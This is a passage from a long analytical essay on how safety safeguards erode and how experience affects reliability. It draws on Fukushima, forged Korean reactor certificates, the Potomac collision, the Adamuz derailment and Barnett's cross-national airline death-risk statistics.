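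The tsunami came four days after that last report. TEPCO (2011) later estimated that the flood around reactors 1 to 4 reached between 11.5 and 15.5 metres above sea level. The water destroyed the seawater pumps and disabled all but one of the emergency diesel generators, many of which stood in basements. The reactors had shut down automatically, but their fuel still needed cooling.

The regulator, the Nuclear and Industrial Safety Agency (NISA), belonged to the ministry that promoted nuclear power. A senior NISA official told Acton and Hibbs that the agency had neither commissioned nor reviewed studies of how far a tsunami might run up the Fukushima Daiichi site. The basic design guidelines did not mention tsunamis by name. In February 2011 NISA allowed reactor 1 to run for another ten years after a review that focused on ageing equipment and did not address the tsunami risk.

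In its July 2012 report, the Japanese parliament's own commission, NAIIC, called the Fukushima accident "a profoundly manmade disaster". It described the relationship between NISA and the companies as regulatory capture. It found that TEPCO and the regulators had known since 2006 that a tsunami reaching the level of the site could cut off all power. TEPCO had treated the danger mainly as a threat to its business, since new rules might force it to stop reactors or might help its opponents in court. When the regulators considered whether plants should prepare for a long power failure, they decided against it and asked the companies to write the justification.

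Some of this is clearer in hindsight. Acton and Hibbs say only that TEPCO "might" have predicted the tsunami if it had followed international practice, and the size of the earthquake surprised seismologists too. But TEPCO could have protected the plant without an accurate forecast by moving generators and batteries uphill or into watertight rooms. European operators strengthened their defences after a storm flooded the Blayais plant in France in 1999, and Japanese companies knew about it.

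Acton and Hibbs also give a figure for how much such upkeep might improve safety. The world's civilian reactors had produced about one major release of radiation per 7,500 years of operation. An IAEA advisory group believed that the same reactors, run according to best practice, should have about one-fifteenth as many, or fewer than one per 110,000 years, though nobody has operated reactors for long enough to check.

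### "Made in Japan"

Kiyoshi Kurokawa, who chaired the commission that investigated the Fukushima nuclear accident, called it a disaster "Made in Japan" in his foreword to the English edition of the commission's report. He blamed habits such as obedience, reluctance to question authority and loyalty to the group, and suggested that other Japanese people in the same jobs might well have done the same. Gerald Curtis, an American scholar of Japanese politics, objected in the *Financial Times* that if culture is to blame, nobody has to take responsibility.

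The Onagawa nuclear plant gives Curtis's objection a good deal of support. It belongs to another Japanese company, Tohoku Electric, and was closer to the earthquake. Synolakis and Kânoğlu report that a committee of its engineers interviewed local people in 1968 and concluded that the highest likely wave was about 3 metres. The engineers also considered the great tsunamis of 869 and 1611, whose height at the site they did not know, and decided to build at 14.8 metres. In 2011 both plants faced waves of about 13 metres, and Onagawa shut down safely.

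National culture cannot easily explain why two Japanese companies under the same regulator chose so differently. Onagawa was also lucky. The earthquake lowered the ground there by a metre, leaving the site less than a metre above the tsunami. Further south, the operator of the Tokai plant had finished a new wall around its seawater pumps two days before the tsunami, and two of the plant's three emergency generators kept working.

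Attitudes inside TEPCO probably mattered. A 2012 review by the American nuclear operators' safety body, cited in International House of Japan (2026), suggested that a habit of challenging assumptions might have helped the company deal with the tsunami. That habit varies between companies, so a country buying Japanese equipment would need to know which company's practices it was getting.

### Forged certificates in South Korea

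South Korea won its first reactor export order in December 2009, for four reactors at Barakah in the United Arab Emirates, and construction began in July 2012. That November, the South Korean government announced that eight suppliers had forged about 60 quality certificates over ten years, covering more than 7,000 parts for domestic reactors. Most of those installed were in two reactors at Yeonggwang, which the operator shut down to replace the parts.

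A more serious discovery followed in May 2013, when an anonymous tip led the nuclear regulator to find that a testing company had falsified results for control cables in four newer reactors. These cables must keep carrying signals to safety equipment through the heat and steam of an accident. The operator also had to replace cables at Shin-Kori 3, the unfinished reactor that served as the model for Barakah. By October, prosecutors had charged 100 people, including a former head of the operator.

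Korean reactors had for years produced about 90 per cent of their possible output, so they were very reliable in the everyday sense. But a cable that would fail in an accident can work perfectly until one happens, and until then the test is the only evidence of its quality. The independence of the people checking the parts was a safeguard, and it had weakened. The Korean case involved fraud, so it differs from the gradual, documented drift that Vaughan described, but in both cases uneventful operation hid the problem.

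The Emirates could not tell from Korea's good operating record whether parts from Korean suppliers were sound. A buyer that relies on the seller's quality checks is exposed to failures in those checks unless it can send inspectors to the factories and repeat the tests in a laboratory.

### The collision at Washington

US air traffic control was one of the original high-reliability organisations. On 29 January 2025, an Army helicopter and an airliner approaching Ronald Reagan Washington National Airport collided over the Potomac River, killing all 67 people aboard. Years earlier, Leveson and colleagues had identified the distance kept between aircraft as a main reason for the system's safety, but that safeguard had weakened.

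The US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) found in *Midair Collision over the Potomac River* (2026) that the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) had placed a helicopter route close to a runway approach and had not carried out the regular reviews its rules required. To keep traffic moving, controllers relied heavily on *visual separation*, in which a pilot reports seeing the other aircraft and agrees to keep clear of it. The investigators described a "gradual normalization" of this practice, which is very close to Vaughan's phrase. On the night of the accident, the helicopter's instructor twice reported seeing the airliner, and the controller approved visual separation each time. The crew had probably never identified the right aircraft among the lights.

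There were plenty of warnings. In their preliminary report, the investigators had counted 85 occasions in just over three years when a helicopter and an airliner near the airport came within 1,500 feet of each other horizontally and 200 feet vertically. Controllers had repeatedly raised concerns. "For years, no one listened," the safety board's chair, Jennifer Homendy, said, according to KTVZ.

The Army had a safety programme, but it collected almost nothing about this danger. In the year before the accident, the brigade's safety manager received five near-miss reports from the helicopter's battalion. Three were about wildlife, one was about covers left open on the ground, and one was about something that happened off duty. The battalion's safety officer spent about three-quarters of his time on occupational safety, and his most recent briefing covered winter hazards such as slips and falls.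 The risk form for the accident flight gave a final rating of "low" in every category.

The collision shows how narrowly the old record has to be read, though one accident does not show that American flying as a whole had become dangerous. La Porte and Consolini's count of years without a collision covered aircraft that controllers were keeping apart by radar, so it is not evidence that pilots can reliably keep apart by eye. The FAA also runs and oversees air traffic control, through separate branches, so the pressure to keep traffic moving came from inside the agency that was meant to resist it.

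### The derailment at Adamuz

Spain has also exported high-speed rail, to Saudi Arabia. In January 2026 a train operated by the private company Iryo derailed near Adamuz on Spain's oldest high-speed line, and an oncoming train ran into the wreck seconds later. Forty-six people died, according to 52spain's *Una catástrofe histórica*.

Within days the rail accident commission, CIAF (2026), reported that a rail had broken at a weld between two lengths of track. Railway Gazette reports that investigators suspect the weld was defective and that about 40 centimetres of rail broke away. They found notches on the Iryo train's right-hand wheels and similar marks on three other trains. El Cronista's *Al descubierto el ferrocarril español* quotes the reasoning that the notches are consistent with wheels striking the edge of a rail that had already broken. If so, the three other trains had probably crossed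 the break earlier, and nobody examined the marks on their wheels in time.

The safeguards that weakened here were the track itself and the checks that should have found a bad joint. The March update from CIAF places the break inside a *track circuit*, a stretch of line where the signalling system passes a current through the rails to detect trains. A clean break can interrupt the current, but a partial one may not, so the railway still needs inspections. If the weld was defective, the joint may have been made poorly, or later inspections may have missed its decline, and these problems would need different remedies.

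*El accidente de Adamuz y el estado de las infraestructuras ferroviarias*, a dossier from January 2026, defended the network, saying that serious accidents had fallen 11 per cent since 2018 and that Spanish track was safer than French or German track. Both claims could be true despite the accident, since a national average can improve while one weld gets worse. Nothing in the case so far suggests that staff had come to accept broken rails as normal. A high-speed line has thousands of welds, and staff have to keep checking them for as long as trains run.

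### The British regulator's warnings

Britain's Office for Nuclear Regulation published its chief inspector's latest annual report on 8 October 2026. According to nuclear-news' *Nuclear regulator says sector safe and secure but calls for stronger leadership* (2026), the inspector judged the industry safe and secure overall but found accident and incident rates on nuclear sites above their long-term average. These rates concern ordinary industrial safety, such as construction work and fire precautions, and do not mean that a reactor accident was close. The inspector gave more than a page to the Hartlepool power station, where incidents, some of which injured workers, kept increasing while an improvement plan was in place.

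Control of everyday work had weakened, and so had reporting. Some sites reported incidents late and used different thresholds, which makes trends hard to interpret. A year earlier, ONR's *Satisfactory performance in UK nuclear industry, reports regulator* (2025) had recorded a 16 per cent rise in incidents but a slight fall in significant ones. That pattern could reflect worse work or more honest reporting. In either case, the regulator was naming the plant with problems while it was still safe to operate, which NISA had failed to do at Fukushima.

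The regulator's position is changing as well. In August 2026 the energy department replaced the department for work and pensions as its sponsor in government, as ONR (2026) had announced in July. In its corporate plan, ONR (2026) also promises to be "less risk-averse" and to help the industry meet the government's ambitions. Neither change amounts to capture, since excessive caution has drawbacks and a sponsoring department does not decide whether a reactor is safe. But Japan's regulator also answered to a ministry that wanted more nuclear power, so it is worth watching whether ONR still orders expensive repairs when they delay a project.

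### The cost of upkeep

A purchase contract can specify a plant's condition at handover, but keeping it in that condition takes decades of inspections that mostly find nothing and are easy to cut when money is short. The buyer also needs people outside the operator who can detect a decline and force repairs. Japan had a parliament willing to investigate, South Korea had prosecutors, and the United States and Spain had specialist accident investigators. None prevented the failures, but they made it much harder for the operators to carry on as before.

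Correcting a decline can be very expensive, even for a plant that performed well. Japan abolished NISA in 2012, and its new regulator made every reactor meet stricter standards before restarting. Tohoku Electric did not restart a reactor at Onagawa until late 2024, after thirteen years of closure and with a 29-metre sea wall in place. Japan could burn imported gas and coal in the meantime. A country that depended on a single nuclear plant would struggle to close it for even one year, and its regulator would know that when deciding whether to order repairs.

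## How far airline safety differs between countries

Airlines are the best test of how much safety depends on the operator, because nearly identical aircraft fly everywhere. A Boeing 737 comes from the same factory with the same manuals whether the buyer is Norwegian or Nepalese. Reactor accidents are too rare to compare between countries, but the world's airlines make about 38 million flights a year and have a few fatal crashes. If safety depended only on the aircraft, passengers would face about the same risk on every country's airlines.

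Airline safety has differed by a factor of ten or more between the safest and least safe groups of countries since at least the 1980s. Most of the measurements come from Arnold Barnett, a statistician at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT), who has updated them every few years. His figures also show which countries have caught up and how quickly.

### Two measures of risk

*Death risk per flight* is the chance that a passenger who picks a flight at random will die on it. To calculate it, Barnett takes the proportion of passengers who died on each flight, adds these up to get *V*, and divides by the number of flights *N*:

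$$Q = \frac{V}{N}$$

A crash that kills everyone aboard adds 1 to *V*, and a crash that kills a fifth of the passengers adds 0.2, regardless of the aircraft's size. *Death risk per boarding* is the number of passengers killed divided by the number carried.

The two diverge when crashes happen mostly to small aircraft or mostly to large ones. Imagine an airline that makes a million flights, half on propeller aircraft with 20 passengers and half on jets with 180. It carries 100 million passengers and has a single crash:

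| The crash | Death risk per flight | Death risk per boarding |
|---|---|---|
| Propeller aircraft, all 20 die | 1 in 1 million | 1 in 5 million |
| Jet, all 180 die | 1 in 1 million | 1 in 560,000 |
| Jet, 90 of 180 die | 1 in 2 million | 1 in 1.1 million |

In *Measure for Measure*, Barnett (2007) preferred death risk per flight because a jet that flies into a mountain reflects equally badly on safety whether it is full or half empty. He later changed his mind because this measure overstates the danger to actual passengers. Most passengers travel on larger aircraft, while those in fatal accidents tend to be small. From 2008 to 2017, the aircraft in fatal accidents carried 62 passengers on average, compared with 102 on all scheduled flights (Barnett, 2018, *Airline Safety*).

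Both measures reasonably ignore the length of the flight, since only a small share of fatal accidents happen while cruising. *Analyzing aviation safety* (Oster, Strong and Zorn, 2013) reproduces Boeing figures in which cruising takes up 57 per cent of a typical flight but accounts for 11 per cent of fatal accidents, while final approach and landing take up 4 per cent and account for 36 per cent.

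They also ignore accidents in which nobody dies, which is more surprising because those are far more common and would give a larger sample. In *Passenger-mortality Risk Estimates Provide Perspectives About Airline Safety* (2000), Barnett and Alexander Wang checked whether counting non-fatal events would help. Among large US airlines between 1990 and early 1996, those with more non-fatal accidents and incidents had a slightly lower death risk. The correlation was −0.10 for incidents and −0.34 for serious accidents. With so few airlines, that may be chance, but it doesn't support the idea that non-fatal events predict fatal ones. A new operator's non-fatal events may therefore be a poor guide to its safety while it lacks a meaningful accident record.

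### Three groups of countries

The series begins with *Airline Safety* (1979), which covered 58 large airlines. The safety records of the 18 American domestic carriers differed by less than chance alone would produce, but the differences among the 40 international airlines were too large to be chance. Large carriers from "Westernized" countries were clearly safer than most of those from Latin America, Eastern Europe and the Middle East.

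Barnett and Wang then studied jet flights from 1987 to 1996. On domestic routes, airlines from the developing world had a death risk of about 1 in 500,000 per flight, sixteen times that of airlines from rich democracies. On international routes, their risk was seven times as high. Economic growth did not yet seem to make much difference. Airlines from six fast-developing Asian economies, including South Korea and Singapore, had a risk of 1 in 700,000, and those from a group of former Soviet satellites in Eastern Europe had a risk of 1 in 400,000.

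For 2000 to 2007, Barnett (2010), in *Cross-National Differences in Aviation Safety Records*, divided the world into three groups:

- The traditional First World, such as Western Europe, the United States, Canada and Japan, had a death risk of 1 in 14 million per flight.
- The *advancing nations*, which had either recently become rich, like Singapore, or were industrialising, like Brazil and China, had a risk of 1 in 2 million.
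- The remaining countries had a risk of 1 in 800,000.

INFORMS's *Airline Passengers in Developing Countries Face 13 Times Risk of Crash* (2010) reports that the developing world as a whole had 13 times the First World's risk, and that its more advanced members had seven times. The poorest group's risk works out to about 17 times the First World's. Barnett was puzzled that countries close to the First World in income or life expectancy were so far behind it in air safety, and wondered whether culture might be the reason.

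### How the gap narrowed

*Moving Up* (Barnett, 2013) found that the advancing nations had cut their risk to 1 in 6.6 million per flight in 2008–2012. Per boarding, their risk was almost as low as the First World's, at 1 in 16 million compared with 1 in 18 million. The least developed countries had not improved, and their risk per flight went from 1 in 800,000 to 1 in 600,000, a change small enough to be due to chance.

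| Period | Measure | Safest group | Middle group | Remaining countries |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2000–07 | Per flight | 1 in 14 million | 1 in 2 million | 1 in 800,000 |
| 2008–12 | Per flight | About 1 in 20 million | 1 in 6.6 million | 1 in 600,000 |
| 2008–14 | Per boarding | 1 in 25 million | 1 in 7 million | 1 in 1 million |
| 2008–17, original groups | Per boarding | 1 in 28.8 million | 1 in 10.9 million | 1 in 1.3 million |
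| 2008–17, revised groups | Per boarding | 1 in 33.2 million | 1 in 7.4 million | 1 in 1.2 million |
| 2018–22 | Per boarding | About 1 in 80 million | About 1 in 80 million | About 1 in 2.2 million |

The table shows that progress was unsteady. When two more years of data were included, the death risk in the advancing nations rose from 1 in 16 million boardings back to 1 in 7 million, according to *World Airline Safety* (Barnett, 2015). Malaysia lost two airliners in 2014, one of them shot down over Ukraine.

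The cases of China and the Eastern European members of the European Union look more solid, and Barnett (2020), in *Aviation Safety*, moved both into the safest group. Chinese airlines had one passenger death per 79.6 million boardings from 2008 to 2017, a better record than the First World's. The Eastern European members had no deaths in the same decade, which Barnett calls the Union's strongest performance. Twenty years earlier, their region had been among the most dangerous in his data.

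In the latest study, covering 2018 to 2022, airlines worldwide had one passenger death per 13.7 million boardings. MIT News' *Study: Flying keeps getting safer* reports that the risk was about 1 in 80 million in both of the top two tiers of countries and 36.5 times as high in the third.

These changes are the strongest evidence so far that safety can move between countries. China went from a group with seven times the First World's risk to the top tier in about a decade, and Eastern Europe made an even larger jump in about two. Neither had to become as rich as Switzerland first. But the figures do not show how they did it, and MIT News' *Study: Commercial air travel is safer than ever* notes that Barnett offers no causal explanation. Equipment probably accounts for some of the improvement, because airlines in both places had replaced Soviet-built aircraft with Western ones. Oster and colleagues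 also report that devices warning pilots of approaching ground have nearly eliminated one kind of crash on the aircraft that carry them. But the least developed countries could buy the same devices, and they did not close the gap.

### Too few crashes

All these figures rest on a small number of crashes, so Barnett tests whether the differences could be due to chance. Airlines from the advancing nations made 27 per cent of the combined flights of the advancing nations and the First World. If the two groups were equally safe, each fatal crash would have had a 27 per cent chance of involving an airline from an advancing nation. In the 2008–12 data, the advancing nations' share of the losses was higher than 27 per cent, but not by enough to rule out chance.

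That finding did not hold for long. Barnett (2015), in *How Safe Is It To Fly?*, counted fatal crashes from January 2008 to May 2015. The First World had 9 in 137 million flights, and the advancing nations had 14 in 51 million. The advancing nations still had 27 per cent of the flights, but they now had 14 of the 23 crashes. If the two groups were equally safe, the advancing nations would have at least 14 of the 23 crashes only about once in 1,400 times. This count ignores how many passengers survived each crash, but it suggests that Barnett's readers would have been wrong to conclude in 2013 that the gap had closed.

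The apparent tie in 2018–22 is even weaker evidence. The top two tiers had 153 passenger deaths in those five years, 123 of them in one China Eastern crash in 2022. China was in the first tier by then, so the second tier's figure of 1 in 80 million is based on at most 30 deaths. The crash of one full airliner would have made that tier's risk several times higher.

Results for single countries are even less reliable. Malaysia had no passenger deaths from 2000 to 2007, but Barnett argues that it would have been unreasonable at the start of 2008 to put its true risk at zero rather than at the average for similar countries. By the same reasoning, its passenger deaths in 2014 are not grounds for treating it as unusually dangerous. From 2000 to 2014 as a whole, its record did not differ significantly from that of the other advancing nations.

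The least developed countries had 54 fatal crashes in 29 million flights between 2008 and mid-2015, a rate about 28 times the First World's. With that many crashes, luck cannot explain a difference this large.

### How countries get into the top tier

Sorting countries into tiers by their crash records creates part of the gap between the tiers. Suppose ten countries are equally safe, and by luck five of them have a crash in a given decade. If the top tier consists of the other five, it will have a crash rate of zero for that decade and look much safer than the rest, despite being equally safe.

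Barnett's original groups avoid this problem because he based them on wealth, life expectancy and economists' opinions. For 2008–17, however, he revised them after seeing the results. The last rows of the table for that decade show the effect. With the original groups, the middle group had 2.6 times the risk of the safest. After he promoted China and Eastern Europe, the middle group had 4.5 times the risk, and the gap between the top and bottom groups widened from 22-fold to 28-fold. Both changes came from the regrouping alone, not from any change in airline safety.

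He made the change because the averages for two of the old groups were misleading. Risk varied among the First World countries by less than chance would produce, but each of the other two groups contained countries with clearly different levels of risk. The third tier, which now consists of every country outside the first two tiers, still has this problem. It includes Saudi Arabia, Vietnam and Bangladesh, whose aviation industries have little in common, so its average is a poor guide to the risk in any one of them.

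The data also have gaps. Barnett and Wang had to leave out the former Soviet Union because its records were so disordered, and they estimated the number of flights in many other countries. Oster and colleagues warn that nobody can calculate reliable fatality rates for many parts of the industry, because flight counts are missing for many of the airlines that have fatal accidents.

### Aircraft, terrain and airports

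Poor countries make more use of small propeller aircraft, which are more dangerous even in rich countries. In the 1990s, the death risk on First World domestic flights was 1 in 2.5 million on propeller aircraft and 1 in 13 million on jets, according to *Is It Safe?* (Barnett, 2005). Part of the difference is that small aircraft often serve small airports with less equipment.

Africa is a good place to see how much this matters. IATA (2026), the International Air Transport Association, which represents most of the world's large airlines, gives accident rates by region for 2021 to 2025. These include accidents without deaths:

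| Accidents per million flights | Jets | Turboprops | All aircraft |
|---|---|---|---|
| Africa | 5.37 | 14.40 | 9.37 |
| World | 0.98 | 3.70 | 1.27 |

Turboprops, which are propeller aircraft with turbine engines, make about a tenth of the world's flights but more than a third of Africa's. If African airlines kept their own accident rates for each type of aircraft but flew the world's mix, their overall rate would fall from 9.4 to about 6.3. That would still be five times the world average. The mix of aircraft therefore explains over a third of the excess.

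The difference in safety between countries may depend more on flying conditions than on the airlines. Barnett and Wang found that on routes between rich and developing countries, such as Paris to Karachi, airlines from both had the same death risk, 1 in 600,000 per flight. Yet the rich countries' airlines were far safer at home. The risks on these routes were also similar from 2000 to 2014, at 1 in 2 million for First World carriers and 1 in 2.5 million for the others. Barnett and Wang suggested that difficult flying conditions in developing countries endanger every airline that goes there.

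If they are right, an experienced airline does not keep its home safety record when it flies elsewhere, and a newcomer's poor record may partly reflect its country's airports, air traffic control and mountains. But the comparison is not quite fair, because developing countries' airlines probably put their best crews and newest aircraft on routes to cities such as Paris and Tokyo. The 1987–96 figures also rest on the equivalent of only four or five total losses for each group of airlines, so one group could have been three times as safe as the other without the difference showing in the data.

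National averages cannot show how much of a country's safety record is due to its airlines and how much to the conditions they fly in, because most airlines do much of their flying at home. Barnett normally assigns a crash to the airline's home country, but he found that assigning it to the country where it happened gives almost the same results.

### Jeju Air and Air India

The second tier no longer matches the first, because of two crashes since the end of 2024. On 29 December 2024 a Jeju Air Boeing 737 landed without its wheels down at Muan in South Korea, ran off the runway and hit a concrete structure. The crash killed 175 passengers, according to Cirium, an aviation data company. On 12 June 2025 an Air India Boeing 787 lost power just after takeoff from Ahmedabad. AeroSafety World's *Mixed Results* (2026) reports that 241 of the 242 people aboard and 19 people on the ground died, and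 that the investigation was still open in July 2026.

India and South Korea are both in the second tier. If that tier's airlines carry about a billion passengers a year, which is a rough guess, these two crashes alone put its death risk for 2023 to 2025 at around 1 in 7 million boardings, about the same as in 2008–17. A period chosen because it contains two disasters will look bad, but even over the eight years from 2018 to 2025 the risk would be somewhere near 1 in 15 million. The first tier also had a bad crash, the collision at Washington, but it carries several times as many passengers, so one crash raises its risk less. The second tier is still much safer than it was in 2000, but it has probably not caught up completely with the first.

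South Korea shows how quickly a judgment about a country's airline safety can change. In 2013 Barnett pointed out that South Korean airlines had had a death risk below 1 in 75 million since 2008, which no group of countries had beaten. One fatal landing would have ended that record, and nobody in 2013 could have predicted from the accident figures whether it would happen.

Death risk per flight hardly depends on how many people these crashes killed. IATA calculates a very similar measure called *fatality risk*. In its Asia-Pacific region, this was 0.15 per million flights in both 2024 and 2025, even though the Boeing 787 had far more people aboard than the Boeing 737. The region has about 6.5 million flights a year, so one crash that kills almost everyone aboard is enough to produce that figure.

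Other regional results for 2025 are just as sensitive to single events. North America's fatality risk was 0.21 per million, higher than Asia-Pacific's, and the Washington collision alone accounts for about half of it. Africa's risk rose from zero in 2024 to 2.19 per million, the highest of any region. The Middle East and North Africa have had no fatal airline accidents by this measure since 2019, a striking change from the 1979 study. But those airlines have made perhaps 10 million flights in that time, so by the rule of three their true risk could still be as high as 1 in 3.3 million.

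Worldwide, the crashes did not reverse the long improvement. ICAO (2026), the United Nations' civil aviation agency, counted 387 deaths in 2025 involving scheduled flights, which carried nearly 5 billion passengers. That is 78 deaths per billion passengers, up from 65 in 2024. The 2025 rate, about 1 in 13 million, is close to Barnett's figure for 2018–22, although ICAO's total includes people on the ground. IATA counted 394 deaths on board in 2025, compared with a five-year average of 198.

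ICAO's count of fatal accidents fell from 10 in 2024 to 4 in 2025, while IATA's rose from 7 to 8. The two organisations define accidents differently, and IATA also includes cargo and charter flights. Both counts are too small for one year's change to mean much.

### Forty or fifty years behind

Barnett told MIT News that today's higher-risk countries have about the same risk as the safest countries had 40 to 50 years ago. His figures per flight fit this quite well. The death risk in the least developed countries was 1 in 700,000 from 2008 to 2014, which falls between the First World's 1 in 400,000 in the 1960s and 1 in 1 million in the 1970s.

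Millions of people flew in the 1970s and thought it reasonably safe. Barnett describes the difference between countries as one "between safe and very safe". At the third tier's present risk of about 1 in 2.2 million, someone who took a flight every day would go 6,000 years, on average, before dying in a crash. That risk is low enough for a government that only wants flying to be safer than its roads.

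The comparison with the 1970s suggests that better equipment improves safety less than one might hope. Airlines then had no collision-avoidance systems, no satellite navigation and much cruder flight simulators. Airlines in poor countries can now buy all of these, along with far more reliable engines, and can learn from fifty years of other people's accident reports. These advantages should make them much safer than the leading airlines were in the 1970s, but they fall short of that. Small aircraft and poorly equipped airports explain some of the shortfall, and the rest must come from how people run and oversee the airlines.

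The third tier is getting safer. Its risk per boarding fell from 1 in 400,000 in 1998–2007 to 1 in 1.2 million in 2008–17, and roughly halved again by 2018–22. But the safest countries improved about as fast. The world's risk has halved roughly every ten years since the late 1960s, and at that pace the third tier would need about fifty years to reach the first tier's current level. Countries can catch up faster, as China and Eastern Europe did when they joined the safest countries in ten to twenty years.

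## Whether inexperience itself is dangerous

A country that runs a technology for the first time often has a weak regulator too, so a poor safety record could come from inexperience or from weak regulation. Accidents caused by inexperience should become less frequent as the operator gains experience, while those caused by poor inspection may be just as frequent twenty years later. Researchers can try to separate the two causes by comparing new and established operators in one country, where both answer to the same regulator.

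### Learning curves

A *learning curve* describes performance as a function of accumulated operation. In its usual form, the rate of trouble *r* in the *n*th unit of experience is

$$r(n) = a\,n^{-b}$$

where *a* is the rate at the start and *b* sets the speed of learning. Each doubling of experience multiplies the rate by the same number, 2⁻ᵇ, known as the *progress ratio*. A low ratio means fast learning. For the price of gas turbines, Boyd, Malburg and Cavallo (2002), in *Estimates of Learning by Doing in the Manufacture of Electric Power Gas Turbines*, found ratios between 0.83 and 0.95.

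Suppose a new operator has ten unplanned shutdowns in its first reactor-year and a progress ratio of 0.8. It would have eight in the second year, 6.4 in the fourth and about five in the eighth. Getting down to one a year would take nearly 1,300 reactor-years.

Some of the trouble may have nothing to do with inexperience. A constant *c* can stand for that part:

$$r(n) = c + a\,n^{-b}$$

A weak regulator or a badly equipped airport belongs in *c*, because more operating experience does not fix it. If *c* and *a* are both five, the operator again starts with ten shutdowns, but it has nine in the second year, 7.6 in the eighth and never fewer than five. The two operators differ by only one shutdown in the second year, so a government could hardly tell from early results which one it has.

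### New airlines in the United States

The US deregulated airline competition in 1978, which let in many new airlines. They used the same airports and air traffic control as the old airlines and answered to the same regulator, the FAA. Barnett and Higgins (1989) found that the death risk per flight in 1979–86 was twelve times as high on the new jet airlines as on the established trunk airlines. They found a smaller, eightfold gap between the flag carriers of rich democracies and those of communist and developing countries.

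The twelvefold figure depends on very few crashes. *Fear of Flying?*, by the economist Nancy Rose (1991), points out that only three of the 19 new airlines had any passenger deaths, in one accident each. It gives their combined risk as 1 in 870,000 flights, against 1 in 11.8 million for established carriers. Three crashes count as at most three total losses, so the new airlines cannot have made more than about 2.6 million flights between them. At the established carriers' rate, that many flights would have produced the equivalent of about 0.2 total losses. Luck is therefore unlikely to explain the whole gap, but there were too few crashes to tell with confidence whether the true figure was twelve or four. The other 16 airlines had no passenger deaths, but they had flown too little for this to be strong evidence that they were safe.

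Later studies used more common events. The US General Accounting Office (GAO, 1996), in *New Airlines Illustrate Long-Standing Problems in FAA's Inspection Program*, compared 79 airlines in their first five years with older ones. Savage (1999), in *Aviation Deregulation and Safety in the United States*, made a quicker comparison of jet airlines:

| Events per million departures | Period | New airlines | Established airlines | Source |
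|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fatal accidents | 1979–85 | 0.90 | 0.22 | Oster and Zorn, in Rose |
| Accidents that began with pilot error | 1979–85 | 0.60 | 0.16 | Oster and Zorn, in Rose |
| All accidents | 1990–94 | 6.0 | 3.6 | GAO |
| Incidents | 1990–94 | 81 | 54 | GAO |
| Pilot deviations from rules or instructions | 1991–95 | 15 | 25 | Savage |

Most of the evidence in the table counts against the new airlines, but other research does not. Rose describes a study of 105 carriers in which new airlines had fewer than half as many accidents as established ones, other things being equal. Adib Kanafani and Theodore Keeler compared 25 new airlines with 20 established ones and could not show that the new ones were less safe. Oster (2012) concluded that small numbers make the effect hard to assess but that it was not large.

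The disagreement is partly about which airlines count as new. Most studies included Pacific Southwest Airlines, which had flown within California since 1948 and was new only to routes between states. It is also about which events to count, since an accident can be anything from a broken leg to the loss of everyone aboard. Rose's own analysis of 35 airlines found that those with more operating experience had fewer fatal accidents and fewer incidents, but hardly fewer accidents in total. Her result suggests that experience helps most in preventing the most serious accidents, though it covers only large American carriers.

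### Growing too fast

The new airlines' incident rates rose at first instead of falling steadily with experience. Among commuter airlines, which fly small aircraft, GAO found that newcomers began at about the same rate as established companies. Their rate had doubled by the third year, and then it fell. Larger new airlines had more than three times as many incidents per departure in their second year as in their first. These yearly rates are based on few incidents (the larger new airlines had 34 in all), but FAA officials plausibly attributed the increases to companies adding aircraft faster than they could train staff and organise maintenance.

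An airline that doubles its staff every year has half its people in their first year there, however old the company is. ValuJet grew even faster, from two aircraft when it started in October 1993 to 47 about two years later. Inspectors found 35 violations in its first year, including an aircraft that had made more than 140 flights with a leaking hydraulic line, and the FAA fined it $8,500 for the two most serious. In May 1996 one of its aircraft caught fire and crashed near Miami, killing all 110 people aboard. An FAA analysis nine days before the crash had found that ValuJet dominated the accident data for low-cost airlines, according to Government Executive's *In Wake of ValuJet Crash, More Turbulence* (1996). One fast-growing company can therefore make new airlines as a group look dangerous, and more than half of those in the GAO study had no incidents.

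ValuJet also shows that airlines with the same regulator may not get the same oversight. The FAA inspected large new airlines about three times as often per departure as established ones, which partly explains why it took eight times as many enforcement actions against them. Even per inspection, it took about 2.5 times as many. But until the end of 1994 it inspected ValuJet only a third as often as other large newcomers, although ValuJet's incident rate was 40 per cent above their average. The FAA had been even shorter of inspectors in the first years after deregulation. Savage reports that the number per airline fell from 4 in 1978 to 1.5 in 1985. Some of the new airlines' extra risk in those years may therefore have come from weak oversight.

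Most of the 19 airlines that Barnett and Higgins studied had gone out of business by 1991. When weak companies close, the industry's average safety record improves even if the surviving companies have learned nothing. This may partly explain why Oster and colleagues found little variation in safety among the developed world's major airlines in the 2000s. A country with a single state-owned nuclear operator can't rely on this process, because its government will probably keep a poor operator in business.

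### The first years of a reactor

A *trip* is a sudden unplanned shutdown of a reactor, usually by its automatic protection system. Eisenhut (1984), in *1983 Reactor Trip Statistics*, counted 499 trips at 77 American plants in 1983, or 6.5 per plant. Plants with less than two years of commercial operation averaged 14.5. A trip is not an accident and usually means the protection worked, but each one puts demands on the safety equipment and the operators.

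New machinery has faults of its own, so these figures don't prove that the staff were the problem. A study for the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) by Thomas Wolf (1986) offers stronger evidence, because all 19 reactors in it were new but only eight belonged to companies that had never run a reactor. Wolf counted every activation of the protection system, including some that moved no control rods, and found that the reactors clustered around either 1 or 2.5 activations a month. Six of the eight reactors with first-time owners were in the higher group, compared with one of the other eleven.

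If experience made no difference, a split at least that uneven would occur about once in 160 times. That figure slightly overstates the strength of the evidence, because Wolf identified the two groups from the data. But the make of reactor does not explain the split, because the six reactors came from three different manufacturers.

The newcomers improved at some things quickly. In Wolf's count of all reportable events, the worse half of the reactors started at more than eight a month, but every reactor with more than a year's operation was down to about three. Activations of the protection system stayed level throughout his study, which covered less than three years of operation for even the oldest reactor. Eisenhut's older plants had fewer trips, so activations probably decline with experience too, but this takes longer than a year.

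### Whose experience counts

After two years, a company with four new reactors has eight reactor-years of experience if it pools what its crews learn, while a crew that learns alone has two. On the first curve above, which has a progress ratio of 0.8, each reactor would have just under five shutdowns in its third year with pooling and about seven without it.

France pooled its experience on a far larger scale. Lester and McCabe (1993), in *The Effect of Industrial Structure on Learning by Doing in Nuclear Power Plant Operation*, found that experience had significantly improved reactor performance in both France and the United States, and more so in France. French plants shared standard designs, and most sites had several reactors. American utilities had bought several types of reactor and often had only one at a site, which made their performance noticeably worse. The study measured operating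 performance, not safety, but a company that learns to avoid breakdowns probably also learns something about its equipment that is useful in an emergency.

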